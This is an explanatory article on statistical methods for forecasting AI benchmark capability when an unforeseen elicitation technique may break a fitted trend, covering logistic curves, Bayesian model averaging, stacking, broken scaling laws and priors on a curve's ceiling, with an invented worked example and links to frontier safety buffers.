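# Forecasting AI capability when an unforeseen technique may arrive: model averaging, wide ceilings and jump models

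## Why a fitted curve misses a new technique

Forecasters usually estimate what future AI systems will be able to do by fitting a curve to earlier systems' test scores and extending it. The forecast holds only while the methods behind those scores continue to work as they did, and researchers keep inventing new ones, such as a better way to prompt a model, software that lets it use tools, or a different kind of training. Any of these can move a score well outside the range the curve predicted. Statisticians had the same problem long before AI, when forecasting sales and oil prices.

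### Scores and elicitation

The simplest capability score is the percentage of tasks that a model solves on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Other scales are designed to outlast any single benchmark. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model solves half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number.

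All of these measure a model together with a way of using it. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or scaffolding (software around the model that divides up a task or coordinates several copies). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques and expressed the benefit of each as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the model's training computation to get the same improvement without it. For most techniques the factor was more than 5, and for some it was more than 20, while any extra training typically cost under 1 percent as much as the original run. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a factor of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no extra training. These rough figures come from other people's published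 results, and many of the gains held only in one domain.

*Elicitation* also has a narrower sense. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates techniques that make already accessible behavior more likely from techniques that extend what the model can reach. Both can raise scores, so a forecaster of scores has to allow for both. Either kind can cause a *method discontinuity*, which is a break in a capability trend that comes from a new technique rather than from more of the old one.

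### An invented example

In this made-up example, a developer tests one model on a fixed set of tasks and increases its elicitation effort, always using the same method. At the starting effort, the model solves 12 percent of the tasks. The developer then doubles the effort five times, and the score rises to 20, 29, 35, 38 and 39 percent. The second doubling added nine points and the fifth added one, so the method looks nearly exhausted.

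To forecast the next score, the developer picks a *curve family*, a formula with free parameters. The S-shaped logistic is a natural choice:

p(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the number of doublings of effort and p(x) is the score. L is the *ceiling*, which the curve approaches but never passes; m is the midpoint, where the score is half the ceiling; and k sets the steepness. Least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data, gives a ceiling of about 40 percent, a midpoint of 0.97 doublings and a steepness of 0.91. The curve passes within half a percentage point of all six scores.

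For a sixth doubling, the fitted curve gives just under 40 percent. A careful developer also wants a *prediction interval*, which *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) defines as a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. The textbook interval is the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of the forecast error. Here, the 95 percent interval runs from about 38 to 41 percent. Accounting for the random choice of test tasks would widen it by about four points either way for a test of 500 tasks.

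Then someone finds a new technique, and the same model, at the effort that used to yield 39 percent, solves about 63 percent.

The size of that jump is easiest to state in *log odds*. The log odds of a success rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm. A success rate of 39 percent has log odds of log(0.39/0.61), or −0.45. The technique adds 1.0, which gives 0.55, or a success rate of 63 percent. Log odds have no upper or lower bound, so a gain of fixed size can never push a success rate past 100 percent. The same gain of 1.0 would raise a model's success rate from 5 percent to about 13 percent, or from 90 percent to about 96 percent.

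The log-odds scale comes from the theory of testing people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, apply that theory to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their baseline model, the log odds of success equal the system's ability minus β times the base-2 logarithm of the task's human completion time. A technique that adds 1.0 to ability therefore lengthens the time horizon by 1/β doublings, whatever the system's starting ability. Their own models fit better and don't assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. In these, estimated difficulty barely changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in log odds produces a large gain in minutes over that range. The size of a past jump measured in minutes thus depends partly on the system's starting ability, which is a reason for forecasters to record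 jumps in log odds.

### What the interval covers

The interval from 38 to 41 percent is calculated correctly. It accounts for noise in the scores and error in the three parameters, assuming that the logistic is the right curve and that the old method stays in use.

Bayesian notation makes the assumption visible. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to a quantity, such as the ceiling, before taking the data into account. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data at each possible value, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the *posterior*. The *predictive distribution*, the probabilities for future scores, is an average over the posterior:

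p(future score | data, M) = ∫ p(future score | θ, M) p(θ | data, M) dθ

θ stands for the parameters L, k and m. The first factor under the integral contains the noise, and the second contains the parameter error. M is what the forecaster holds fixed, namely the logistic family and, usually without saying so, the elicitation method that produced the six scores. More data from the old method would not help, because it would narrow the estimate of the ceiling around 40 percent and make 63 percent look even less likely.

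*Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman on R-bloggers, lists four sources of uncertainty in forecasts of this type: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. In a test by Hyndman and colleagues, nominal 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing, a widely used class of methods, contained only 71 to 87 percent of the held-back values. Chatfield gives much the same diagnosis and adds sudden shifts, such as the 1973 oil crisis, which are notoriously hard to predict. A new elicitation technique is also a sudden shift of this kind.

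METR's best-known forecast has the same gap, as METR pointed out. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Extending the trend, they forecast a horizon of one working month around mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. They calculated the interval by perturbing the data 10,000 times, varying the tasks, runs, models and some scoring choices. In the caption to the result, they warn that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these two account for most of their uncertainty.

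A close fit also doesn't show that the curve has the right shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for how a model's scores rise with the computation spent on *reinforcement learning*, which trains the model by rewarding good answers. One formula levels off at a ceiling and the other climbs indefinitely, yet both explain more than 99 percent of the variation, on average, over the range used for fitting.

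Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its fastest point in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, though they grant that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimize different things. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a later 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, lists this forecast first among plateaus that forecasters called too early. Ge and colleagues had acknowledged that their forecast depends entirely on whether there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, the 2024 systems trained to work through a problem before answering. They leave that question to people who know the field.

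Fitted curves have a partial defense, because a trend across many years of models already includes the techniques that arrived along the way. The six invented scores lack this defense because they come from one model and one method. The essay's example of such a trend is the airspeed record, a single rising line made up of three or four engine technologies, each with its own limit. In a mathematical counterpart, Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints keeps growing until the last midpoint, then flattens. Extending such a trend assumes that new techniques will keep arriving at roughly the old pace. That assumption may well be sensible, but the ordinary interval is computed as if it were certain.

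### Level, slope and ceiling

A new technique can raise the whole curve, make it steeper, or lift its ceiling. The table applies each change separately to the invented scores, which are percentages of tasks solved.

| Doublings of effort | Old method | Higher level (+1.0 log odds) | Steeper slope (k doubled, same start) | Higher ceiling (80 instead of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 24 |
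| 1 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 40 |
| 2 | 29 | 53 | 38 | 58 |
| 3 | 35 | 59 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 38 | 62 | 40 | 76 |
| 5 | 39 | 63 | 40 | 78 |

A higher level raises the model's log odds by the same amount whatever the effort. In percentages, this also raises the plateau from 40% to about 64%, so a change of level alone in log odds can look like a new ceiling in percentages, and forecasters have to say which scale they mean. A steeper slope makes each doubling of effort add more. This saves a lot of effort for a developer at the start of the curve but adds only about one point for a developer already on the plateau. A higher ceiling helps most at high effort.

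One new score is rarely enough to tell which change has occurred. A steeper slope alone can't explain a result of 63 percent after five doublings, but either a ceiling of 65 percent or a gain of 1.0 in log odds could. The developer could tell these two apart by repeating the smallest-scale test with the new technique. The score would be 27 percent if the technique had added 1.0 in log odds, and about 20 percent if it had raised the ceiling.

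Real training methods differ in these ways. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for language models. Their curve is the logistic above with the logarithm of computation in place of x, so ceiling, steepness and midpoint are again separate parameters. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling on mathematics problems from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain of 0.37 in log odds. A scheme that kept the processors busy left the ceiling about the same but approached it with less computation. Some methods that were ahead at small amounts of computation fell behind at large amounts.

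The same experiments provide the best evidence for curve fitting. Khatri and colleagues kept the method fixed throughout a training run, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results closely matched the curve. Extrapolation can work very well when the method stays fixed, but a technical repair as small as the precision change can make it fail.

### Why the gap matters for safety

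A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities with the techniques available at the time, but users, and anyone who steals the model, will have later ones. The developer must therefore judge how far the measured capability could rise before the next test. In the invented example, suppose the developer considers the model dangerous once it can solve 50 percent of the tasks. A developer who relied on the interval that stops at 41 percent would clear the model, but with the new technique it would pass 50 percent without retraining.

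For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a *safety buffer*, in which protective measures start at capability levels below those known to be hazardous. Companies have adopted the idea. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds that should go off when a model might reach a critical capability level before the company next assesses it. Google also tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and computing power. It says it may adjust the thresholds if the pace of progress makes its safety buffer too small, but gives no formula for the buffer's size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded earlier wording of this kind. It interpreted the buffer as an allowance for later enhancements and scored the explanation at 25 percent, partly because it lacked detail on any underlying forecasting.

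The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for the forecast more directly. Under it, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A distribution that assumes developers will keep using today's methods would fit the format but leave out much of the risk.

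### Three remedies

Three statistical methods can account for a possible new technique in the forecast. *Bayesian model averaging* combines the forecasts of several curve families, weighting each by its posterior probability. A *wide prior on the ceiling* gives non-negligible probability to limits far above the latest scores, even when those scores have begun to flatten. A *jump process* adds sudden jumps at random times to a smooth trend, and its *arrival rate* is the expected number of jumps per year.

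Any of these methods will widen the 38 to 41 percent interval until it includes 63. How much probability 63 gets depends on the weights, the width of the prior, or the rate and size of the jumps, and the six smooth scores contain almost no information about any of these. Forecasters have to calibrate them using data from the few occasions when a new technique visibly broke a trend. *Calibration* also means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and checking that takes even more cases, because a 10 percent forecast can only be tested over many chances for the event to happen. It is unclear whether a handful of episodes is enough for either task, or whether the wider interval only reflects the forecaster's initial uncertainty.

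## Averaging over several curve families

The logistic is one of many formulas that rise and then flatten. Several could fit the same six scores closely and still give different forecasts, as the S-curve and the exponential do for METR's time horizons. A forecaster who chooses one family because its parameters are easy to estimate gets only what *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) calls "spurious certainty". Bayesian model averaging keeps several families instead.

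### The formula and an example

The forecaster lists K families, M₁ to M_K, fits each one separately and averages their predictive distributions:

p(future score | data) = Σₖ p(future score | data, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | data)

The weight on each family is its posterior probability:

p(Mₖ | data) = p(data | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(data | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the probability that the forecaster gave the family in advance. The other factor, p(data | Mₖ), is the *marginal likelihood*:

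p(data | Mₖ) = ∫ p(data | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

A curve family's marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed scores averaged over every parameter value the prior allows, not just the best-fitting ones. A family that could fit almost any data therefore gets less credit for fitting these scores.

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to know the score after ten doublings of effort, by which point the families' forecasts differ. The logistic predicts 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A slower curve, which takes longer to flatten, predicts 46 percent with a standard deviation of 3. A two-stage curve, which stalls and then rises again, predicts 58 percent with a standard deviation of 5. Their weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and each forecast is normally distributed.

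If wₖ is the weight of a curve, μₖ its forecast, σₖ its standard deviation and μ the weighted mean of the forecasts, the variance of the combined forecast splits in two:

variance = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. The table gives both, along with the result of weighting the three curves equally.

| | Weights 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | Equal weights |
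|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| Variance within models | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Variance between models | 8.7 | 56.0 |
| 95 percent interval | 36% to 50% | 37% to 65% |
| Probability of a score above 63.5% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

With the unequal weights, disagreement between the curves makes up almost two thirds of the variance, and a developer who used only the logistic would miss that part entirely. Even so, the interval stops at 50 percent, while the new technique scored roughly 63.5 percent. Only the two-stage curve gives any real chance of exceeding that score, at 13.6 percent. The averaged probability is therefore 0.3 percent when that curve has a weight of 0.02 and 4.5 percent when it has a weight of one third. The three forecasts are the same in both columns, so the weights alone change the answer by a factor of almost 17.

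The developer also has to report the whole distribution. A single normal curve with the same mean and variance as the weighted forecast would assign a probability of less than one in a billion to values above 63.5 percent.

### Where the weights come from

The integral in the marginal likelihood is usually too hard to calculate exactly. A common shortcut is the *Bayesian information criterion*:

BIC = d ln n − 2 ln L̂

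Here d is the number of free parameters, n is the number of data points and L̂ is the likelihood at the best fit. *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026) explains that exp(−BIC/2) approximates the marginal likelihood if the priors on the parameters are diffuse. If the models also start out equally probable, dividing each model's value by the total gives its weight. The forecaster doesn't have to specify a prior for the parameters, but the approximation is rough. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) cites a 1995 result by Kass and Raftery that its relative error doesn't vanish even in large samples, and concludes that nobody should use it to calculate exact posterior probabilities.

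BIC weights can depend on tiny differences in fit. For curves with the same number of parameters, and with noise estimated from the fit, the weight is proportional to the curve's typical miss raised to the power −n, where n is the number of scores. The logistic typically misses the six invented scores by about 0.3 percentage points. A curve that missed by 0.45 points, roughly as the slower curve does, would get about one eleventh of the logistic's weight. This elevenfold gap comes from a difference of 0.15 points, yet the choice of test tasks could easily shift the scores by several points. With sixty scores and the same typical misses, the odds in favor of the logistic would be more than 30 billion to one.

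If the two-stage curve's second rise lies entirely beyond the sixth score, the height, timing and steepness of that rise don't affect the probability of the six scores. The curve then has the same exact marginal likelihood as the plain logistic, so the data leave the odds between the two unchanged, and the weight on a second rise is the forecaster's prior opinion. BIC still penalizes the two-stage curve for its three extra parameters, dividing its weight by 6^1.5, or about 15, even though the scores contain no evidence against a second rise.

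Exact calculation of a family's posterior probability is sensitive to the priors on its parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centered on 0. The prior is essentially flat over that range whether its standard deviation is 10, 100 or 1,000, so the model's own forecast hardly changes. Yet raising the standard deviation from 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10. A similar change to the prior on one parameter of the two-stage curve would cut the chance of a score above 63.5 percent from 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent.

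The weights also depend on which curves are listed. If the developer added four near-copies of the logistic, each with the same prior probability as the original, the two-stage curve's share would fall from 0.02 to about 0.004. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, adding duplicates of a wrong model likewise raised its total weight and made the averaged forecast worse. A forecaster who gathers every S-curve in the literature may therefore end up with a narrower forecast than one who lists a few very different curves.

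### When the right curve is not on the list

Averaging has a theoretical guarantee when one of the candidates is the process that produced the data, a case statisticians call *M-closed*. In the *M-open* case, the true process isn't among the candidates and nobody can write it down. Standard averaging assumes the M-closed case, as *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out. A series of capability scores that an unforeseen technique may interrupt is M-open, because the forecaster doesn't know the technique's effect and so can't add it to the model.

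In the M-open case, more data push the weights toward whichever candidate is closest to the truth, even if it isn't very close. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so all are wrong. On average, each data point adds 0.1 to the log odds in favor of mean 3 over mean 4. After 200 points the expected log odds are 20, which corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one.

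A more basic limit is that the combined probability of any event is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the example, no choice of weights can put the chance of passing 63.5 percent above 13.6 percent. If the developer had listed only curves that flatten near 40 percent, the chance would have been practically zero whatever the weights. Model averaging can therefore protect a forecaster against choosing the wrong curve from a list, but it can protect against a new technique only if at least one candidate already allows for a jump as large as the one the technique causes.

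### Stacking

*Stacking* is an alternative way to choose the weights. The forecaster leaves out one data point at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing point. The weights are those that would have made the combined forecast do best:

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

Here yᵢ is the missing point and y₋ᵢ is all the others. The weights now measure only how much each model contributes to a good prediction, not the probability that the model is true.

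In the example with eight wrong candidates, stacking mixes several of them, and its forecasts scored better than those from Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples. Duplicate models don't affect stacking. Yao and colleagues also tried a regression problem in which the true model was on the list. Bayesian averaging did badly even there, because of the priors on the parameters, while stacking found the right model once the sample was large. Statisticians still recommend replacing Bayesian averaging with stacking. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes this for a system in which a language model writes the candidate models, since there is no reason to expect a true one among them.

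Stacking helps much less with the problem of a new technique. It weights models by how well they predict scores that already exist, and all six invented scores came from the old method, so a curve with a later jump gains nothing from them. Yao and colleagues also warn that the weights can be unstable in small samples. They found the leave-one-out estimates poor with fewer than five data points per parameter, so a three-parameter curve would need about 15 scores, and the developer has six. Leaving out a score from the middle of a series also tests interpolation, which is easier than forecasting. A forecaster could hold back the latest scores instead, and a long series that already spanned several new techniques might then favor models that allow for them. The combined forecast would still be an average of the candidates, with the same upper limit on the probability of a jump.

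Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, which removes the need to choose weights. They treat averaging as a fallback for when building that model is too much work.

### Learning curves

Machine learning researchers ran into these problems while trying to save computing time. A *learning curve* shows a model's accuracy during training, and a researcher who can extrapolate it can stop unpromising runs early. In *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) first tried Bayesian averaging over ten curve families, but abandoned it because it often concentrated the weight on a single imperfect curve.

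They replaced it with a weighted sum of the curves themselves:

f(t) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(t | θₖ)

Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the curves is right but unknown, whereas the weighted sum is a new curve that can take shapes none of its components can. The researchers treated the weights as unknown and estimated them along with the other parameters. Even so, on 800 learning curves, the 90 percent intervals contained only 30 percent of the final accuracies, and another 59 percent fell below the intervals. The prior favored continued improvement and fitted badly where real curves went flat. The researchers accepted this because stopping a good run is a worse mistake than continuing a bad one.

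The full version, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, used eleven curve families and ruled out any combined curve that ended lower than it began. Its method stopped a run when the predicted chance of beating the best result so far was below 5 percent, which roughly halved the time needed to find good settings.

Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, made the calculation more than 10,000 times faster. They drew 10 million artificial learning curves from a prior with three families and trained a neural network to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. The trained network, LC-PFN, produces a predictive distribution for a new curve in a single step. Using it to stop bad runs gave speed-ups of two to six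 times on 45 of 53 datasets. This approach failed on all three tasks from one benchmark, as did simpler stopping rules, and the researchers suspect the cause was a bend in those curves unlike anything in the prior. When only a short stretch of those curves was available, the slower 2015 method predicted them better with its eleven families, so a longer and more varied list of families sometimes helps.

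### Curves with breaks

Both methods assumed that a curve has one basic shape from start to finish. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change direction. It describes a model's error y as some quantity x grows, such as the amount of training data. In the notation of later work it reads:

y = c + a x^(−b) × Πᵢ (1 + (x/eᵢ)^(1/sᵢ))^(−Δbᵢ sᵢ)

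Without the product, this is a power law that falls toward a floor of c. Each factor in the product adds a break at x = eᵢ. Far below the break the factor is close to 1, and far above it the exponent b becomes b + Δbᵢ. The constant sᵢ sets how gradual the change is. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that the formula often needs only a few breaks to fit a whole curve and that it extrapolated quite accurately. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a formula with several inputs and tests it on held-back points in the same way.

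A break beyond the range of the data is harder to detect the sharper it is. Suppose x has reached half of eᵢ and Δbᵢ is 0.5. With sᵢ = 1, the coming break already lowers the part of the error above the floor by 18 percent, so there is something to detect. With a sharper break, at sᵢ = 0.1, the reduction is only about 0.005 percent. Caballero has written in an online comment that a sufficiently sharp break gives no sign of when it will occur, and that predicting even a smooth one takes a very large number of repeated training runs. A new technique invented next year would presumably cause a sharp break.

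### A network that learns from synthetic curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, combined the two lines of work. They used the approach of Adriaensen and colleagues, but with a prior that includes breaks. It produces three kinds of error curve:

- curves that fall without a break;
- curves that fall throughout but have one to three breaks at random places;
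- curves that fall, rise and fall again. This is *double descent*, which sometimes happens as models or datasets grow.

Each falling segment is either a power law that levels off or a curve that can stay flat for a while before it drops. Each rising segment is S-shaped. Lee and colleagues drew the parameters at random, rescaled the segments, joined them end to end and added noise. They chose the parameter ranges by hand so the results would look like real curves.

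They then trained a network on 1.6 million of these synthetic curves. They picked a cutoff for each curve, showed the network the points before it, and adjusted the network to give higher probability to the points after it. They also scored how well the network reproduced the points it had seen. With enough training on the hidden points, such a network approaches the exact Bayesian forecast under the prior. It therefore averages over curve families and the number of breaks without anyone calculating weights.

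The tests covered 324 real curves. The table compares the typical size of the forecast error, as a percentage of the true value, with that of the best rival method in each group.

| Real curves | Number | Lee and colleagues' network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 2.8% | 4.1% (broken scaling law) |
| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 1.9% | 2.2% (broken scaling law) |
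| Large language models | 192 | 2.7% | 2.9% (LC-PFN) |
| Double descent | 16 | 3.4% | 4.7% (broken scaling law) |

The network also gave the highest average log probability to the held-back points in three of the four groups, and it was level with LC-PFN on the large language models. Including breaks in the prior clearly helped on most of the data, though it slightly worsened the log probabilities for the language tasks, whose curves were simple. However, Lee and colleagues had looked at real curves when they set the prior, so the test wasn't entirely blind.

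Calibration was less impressive. Lee and colleagues report the average squared gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. Their network had the smallest average in every group except image classification, but the values, from 0.05 to 0.11, correspond to typical gaps of about 23 to 34 percentage points. If they calculated the average separately for each curve, short curves would inflate it, but the intervals are still hard to call reliable.

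### Training the network not to expect breaks

Lee and colleagues always placed the cutoff after the last break in a falling curve with breaks, and during the rise or the final fall in a double-descent curve. The training data often showed a rising error turning downward after the cutoff, but never a falling error changing course. The network therefore learned that a normal downward trend continues.

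Lee and colleagues did this on purpose because, they argue, almost anything could happen after a falling segment, and allowing for unexpected breaks led to excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. They offer this as intuition backed by their own observations. Their main comparisons switch the breaks and the rising segments on and off but don't test the cutoff rule. They do show the rule's drawback on a double-descent curve, where the network was given only the first fall and predicted a further one, but the error rose. They call this the only failure among the examples they plot and consider such cases inherently difficult.

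The rule is reasonable for their own purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for more training data, with the same method, needs a sharp forecast and can accept a rare surprise. Forecasts of this kind commonly assume that the method stays the same. For example, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) presents an error band that holds only if the power law does, and notes that changes in the data or the optimization can change the curve itself.

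The rule is wrong for forecasting capabilities when new techniques may arrive. Error in AI usually falls steadily, and a new technique would cause exactly the sudden further drop that the network was trained to rule out. The tests don't show that ruling it out is harmless, because they cover increases in data, model size or training, not changes in method.

The excessive uncertainty probably arose because breaks were so frequent in the synthetic curves. If the breaks and the cutoff both fell uniformly at random, and one, two or three breaks were equally likely, 64 percent of the falling curves with breaks would have had at least one break after the cutoff. A network trained on those curves would routinely predict further breaks. Lee and colleagues could have made future breaks rare instead of removing them.

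Allowing for a rare break lowers a forecast's score only slightly when no break happens. Suppose the developer gives 95 percent of the probability to the logistic forecast of 40 percent, with its standard deviation of 2, and spreads the other 5 percent evenly over scores from 40 to 100 percent. If the old trend continues, the log score (the natural logarithm of the probability density at the actual result) falls by at most 0.05. For comparison, the network's lead over the next-best method on the image curves was 0.31. If the result is 63.5 percent, the allowance raises the log score from about −71 to about −7. It improves the average score if such a result turns up more than about once in 1,200 forecasts.

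The developer still has to choose the 5 percent and the range from 40 to 100, because the existing curve can't supply either.

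## Putting a wide prior on the ceiling

A forecaster can keep the logistic curve and put a wide prior on its ceiling, L, instead of adding more curves. Whether this helps depends on how far up the curve the scores have climbed. Before growth slows, the scores contain almost no information about L, so the forecast just reflects the prior. Once the scores flatten, they determine L well enough that the prior hardly matters.

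### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

In the logistic formula, p(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), the exponential term is much larger than 1 well before the midpoint m. Dropping the 1 gives

p(x) ≈ C e^(kx), with C = L e^(−km)

This is exponential growth at rate k. The ceiling L and the midpoint appear only inside C, so the scores can determine k and C but not L. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k gives the same early curve.

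The approximation leaves out a small term. The exact relation is

p(x) = C e^(kx) × (1 − p(x)/L)

The ceiling affects the curve only through the bracket. When the score is one fortieth of the ceiling, the curve is just 2.5 percent below a pure exponential.

Suppose the developer in the invented example had tested the model only at four, three and two doublings below the starting effort. The fitted curve, with a ceiling of 40 percent, gives scores of 0.43, 1.05 and 2.51 percent. A curve with a ceiling of 80 percent and the same k and C gives 0.43, 1.06 and 2.59 percent. The largest difference is 0.08 points, while a test of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.7 points at a score near 2.5 percent. Telling the two ceilings apart would take roughly 150,000 tasks, even if the developer knew k and C exactly.

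Biologists have the same trouble with growing populations. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that early data can't determine the ceiling, or maximum population size, in a logistic model. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data that run into the middle of the curve make it possible to estimate the ceiling, but with an extremely wide confidence region.

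A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. A logistic's ceiling is identifiable, since three noise-free scores determine all three of the curve's parameters, but Sandberg and colleagues show that this depends on assuming a logistic. They write growth as k × H(y) × y, where y is the current level and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0. In a logistic, H starts to fall immediately, by imperceptible amounts. If H instead stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, the curve is exactly exponential up to that point. Even infinitely many perfect observations with y below 1 then couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 2 from a ceiling of 5.

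### How badly early fits go wrong

Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the outbreak reached its true midpoint, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level. In another simulation, two epidemics with different immunity levels and incubation periods had the same case curve for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

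They also ran a Bayesian test on a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1. They sampled five points before the midpoint, with noise of 0.05, which is larger than the first three true values. Their prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps.

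These averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the prior is centered on the true ceiling of 1. A forecaster who ignored all five points would have answered 1.00 every time. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that the estimate from a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

Their real examples are all forecasts that turned out too low. A paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid infections, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak over the following decades while production rose. These are selected failures, so they don't give an error rate. Ge and colleagues' estimated midpoint for METR's time horizons, less than six months before the release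 of their newest model, fits the same pattern, though it could still be right.

Ceilings are also hard to estimate from AI training runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then improved them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They wanted to fit a logistic curve to each run, but most runs stopped before leveling off, which left the ceiling "weakly identified". They fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computation instead, and caution that this doesn't mean improvement is unlimited. Only their smallest models, with 20 million parameters, came close enough to a plateau to estimate a ceiling. Estimating one for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much reinforcement learning per run.

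### Comparing the prior with the posterior

A Bayesian program produces a posterior for the ceiling whether or not the scores contain any information about it. As *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) points out, the existence of a posterior therefore proves nothing, and the forecaster has to compare it with the prior. A simple measure is *posterior contraction*, which *From Mice to Trains* (2026) defines as

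contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A value near 1 means the data removed most of the uncertainty. If the value is near 0, the data removed almost none of it, so the estimate still mostly reflects the prior.

The contraction for the ceiling would be close to 0 with the three very low scores, but it is above 0.999 with the original six scores and a uniform prior from 0 to 100 percent, even though the formula for the curve is the same. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the same point: labeling a model identifiable or not can mislead, because what a forecaster learns also depends on the particular data obtained.

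The check also works before any testing. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) simulated 1,000 data sets for a planned experiment and calculated the contraction for each. The average was 0.69, but some data sets gave less than 0.5. A developer could do the same to find out whether a planned series of tests would narrow the estimate of the ceiling.

### After the scores flatten

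The last two of the original six scores are 38 and 39 percent. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50 percent misses the six scores by about 2 points on average, compared with 0.3 points for a ceiling of 40. The rule that weights competing curves by their misses puts the odds against a ceiling of 50 at more than 100,000 to one. The scores rule out almost every ceiling above 42, so widening the prior from 0–60 to 0–100 percent changes nothing. Even with an allowance for the random choice of test tasks, the range doesn't reach 50, let alone the new technique's 63 percent.

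A wide prior on this ceiling does not protect against a false plateau, because the contraction of 0.999 applies only to the old method's ceiling.

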